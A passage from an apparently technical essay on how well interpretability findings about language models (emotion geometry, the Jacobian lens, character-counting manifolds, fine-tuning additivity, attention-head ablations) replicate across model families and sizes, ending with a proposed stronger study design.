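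*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* also found mixed results, this time in a larger Gemma model. It used new stories by Claude and found correlations of 0.72 with valence and 0.67 with arousal, compared with 0.81 and 0.66 in the original. But when the PCA used only the 45 emotions with human ratings, the second component no longer tracked arousal. The paper therefore classes valence as replicated and arousal as not. The correlation with valence was already 0.48 in the embeddings, before the first layer had processed the text, so some of the agreement between models may come from word meanings that any language model learns.

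Only some of the Jacobian lens results replicated in a second model family. Anthropic used the lens to argue that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stores intermediate steps of its reasoning along directions linked to words. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). His team used 25 prompts to Anthropic's 1,000 and considered the core claims replicated. The multilingual and typing-error tests worked. In questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the test didn't show that the model used that step. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be due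 to mistakes by his team or to a weaker model.

An independent test on GPT-2 small and medium compared the Jacobian lens with the older logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to an earlier layer. The Jacobian lens was worse at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in the small model and 22 of 23 in the medium one. Leaving out the first tokens of each text, where massive activations occur, improved the Jacobian lens's early-layer results about twentyfold, but it still didn't beat the logit lens at any layer. This doesn't contradict Nanda's result, because GPT-2 is less than a fiftieth of the size of his model, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and predicting tokens is a different task from finding intermediate steps of reasoning.

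The last case is character counting. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line along a curve in a few dimensions, which helps determine when it starts a new line. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in seven open models. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters, trained a linear probe at each layer to read the character count, and ran PCA on the average activation for each count.

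| Model | Best layer | Approximate depth | Variance in the count that the probe explains | Variance in the first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 26% | 87% | 93.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 14% | 85% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 16% | 79% | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 25% | 74% | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 25% | 72% | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 53% | 49% | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 50% | 36% | 78.8% |

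The count is easy to read in most of the models, but the best layer for reading it comes later than in Claude. Size does not explain the differences. Pythia-160M is far smaller than Gemma 3 4B but has a much better probe, and Pythia-410M predicts line breaks correctly 64% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-2 XL, which is more than three times as large. T-Tech suggests that exposure to formatted text during training matters more than size.

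The direction in which the curve turns is arbitrary, because flipping the sign of one component reverses it. The clockwise curves T-Tech reports in Gemma 2 and GPT-2 therefore don't differ meaningfully from the anticlockwise ones in Llama and Qwen. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters, which may reflect the text rather than the models, since T-Tech used a similar line width for every document. PCA also tends to bend any smoothly changing sequence into an arc. Repeating the analysis with 80-character lines would show whether the 155-character period comes from the models or the text.

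### A test with pass marks fixed in advance

All of these replications leave researchers room to decide afterwards what counts as success. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko removed much of that room by developing their tests on six models, freezing the tests, and then running them once on three other models. One property they tested was additivity, which means that applying two fine-tuning updates together changes the model's activations by the sum of what each does alone. A model passed if the relative error was below 0.15.

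| Model | Role in the study | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82M) | Development | 0.07 | Pass |
| Pythia-160M | Development | 0.14 | Pass |
| Pythia-410M | Development | 0.08 | Pass |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Development | 0.14 | Pass |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Development | 0.19 | Fail |
| OPT-1.3B | Development | 0.35 | Fail |
| Pythia-1.4B | Held out | 0.11 | Pass |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Held out | 0.32 | Fail |
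| OLMo-7B-Instruct | Held out | 0.32 | Fail |

Only one of the three held-out models passed, and it came from a family that the researchers had already used in development. The other two came from new families, and both failed. They were also the only models with 7 billion parameters, so their failures could be due to size or to family. Size can't be the whole explanation, because OPT-1.3B failed badly while the slightly larger Pythia-1.4B passed. All three Pythia models passed, so testing only that family would have shown no failures.

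The held-out result is not much worse than the development result. If two thirds of all models passed, as in development, one pass or none out of three would happen about 26% of the time. The failures still show that additivity does not hold in every model at full strength. All nine models passed when the updates were scaled down to 30%, so the results remain consistent with a weaker claim that additivity holds for scaled-down updates. Two of the other properties, both about how well the gradient predicts the effect of a single update, held in all nine models. The activation change from a fine-tuning step did not line up with a steering vector for the same task in any of them.

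### Size and design

Agreement among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters is not evidence about models with 100 million or several hundred billion. Nguyen and colleagues found that most of their steering vectors for different hints aligned with each other in Gemma 3 12B, but not consistently in Gemma 3 4B or Qwen 3.5 9B. One pair in the 4B model had a cosine of −0.84. However, the comparison is confounded because they took these vectors from different layers, and their template-based vectors agreed equally well in both Gemma models.

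A model's design may matter more than its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia, which uses ordinary attention, with Qwen 2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. The table shows how many attention heads Venkatesh had to disable to remove 80% of a model's performance on three tasks: working out which of two people receives something, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling facts.

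| Model | Recipient | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The two families differ far more from each other than models of different sizes within a family do. Venkatesh attributes this to the attention design, but acknowledges that the training data, tokeniser and recipe also differ. The prompts for facts had different formats too. Comparing only two families cannot separate these causes. Size also matters within Qwen, since the most important head for the recipient task is in layer 23 of the smallest model and layer 0 of the other two. Disabling a head in layer 0 can disrupt the input to every later layer, so a large drop in performance may not mean that the head performs the task.

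If Venkatesh is right about attention, recent families at one size are a narrow sample, because they share a size and probably an attention design.

### What replication supports, and a stronger design

Replication in several families rules out a quirk of one checkpoint. Suppose a direction appears by accident in 5% of training runs, and a researcher notices it in one model. The chance that two other independently trained models also have it is 1 in 400. The families don't have to be a random sample, but the models must not share weights, and the measurement must be one that could have failed to find the direction. Replication also makes the result unlikely to depend on one tokeniser or one company's private data.

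When a replication changes several things at once, success is more informative than failure. The Gemma replication of the emotion study changed the model family, the developer and the type of training together. Valence replicated despite all three changes, so none of them removes it. Arousal was less stable, but the replication can't show which change was responsible, or whether arousal is equally unstable in Claude.

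A stronger study would vary these factors separately. It could use three families, three sizes of each and two sets of prompts written by different people, giving 18 sets of eigenvectors. Comparing the two prompt sets within each model would show how much the result depends on the prompts, comparing sizes within a family would show the effect of scale, and comparing families at one size would show the differences that remain between families. At least one family should use a different attention design, and none should derive from another. The researcher should fix the relative depth, the matching method and the threshold for success in advance, and hold out one family for a final test. Repeating the analysis across the Pythia seeds would show how much variation to expect from retraining alone.

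Some groups can test larger models. Nanda's team fitted a Jacobian lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs, and ordinary PCA takes less compute because it needs no gradients. Testing enough families is harder. As with repeats, confirming a rate of at least 95% takes 59 independent successes without a failure, many more families than any study described here has compared. A claim limited to a specific population, such as open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with grouped-query attention, needs a sample of only that population.
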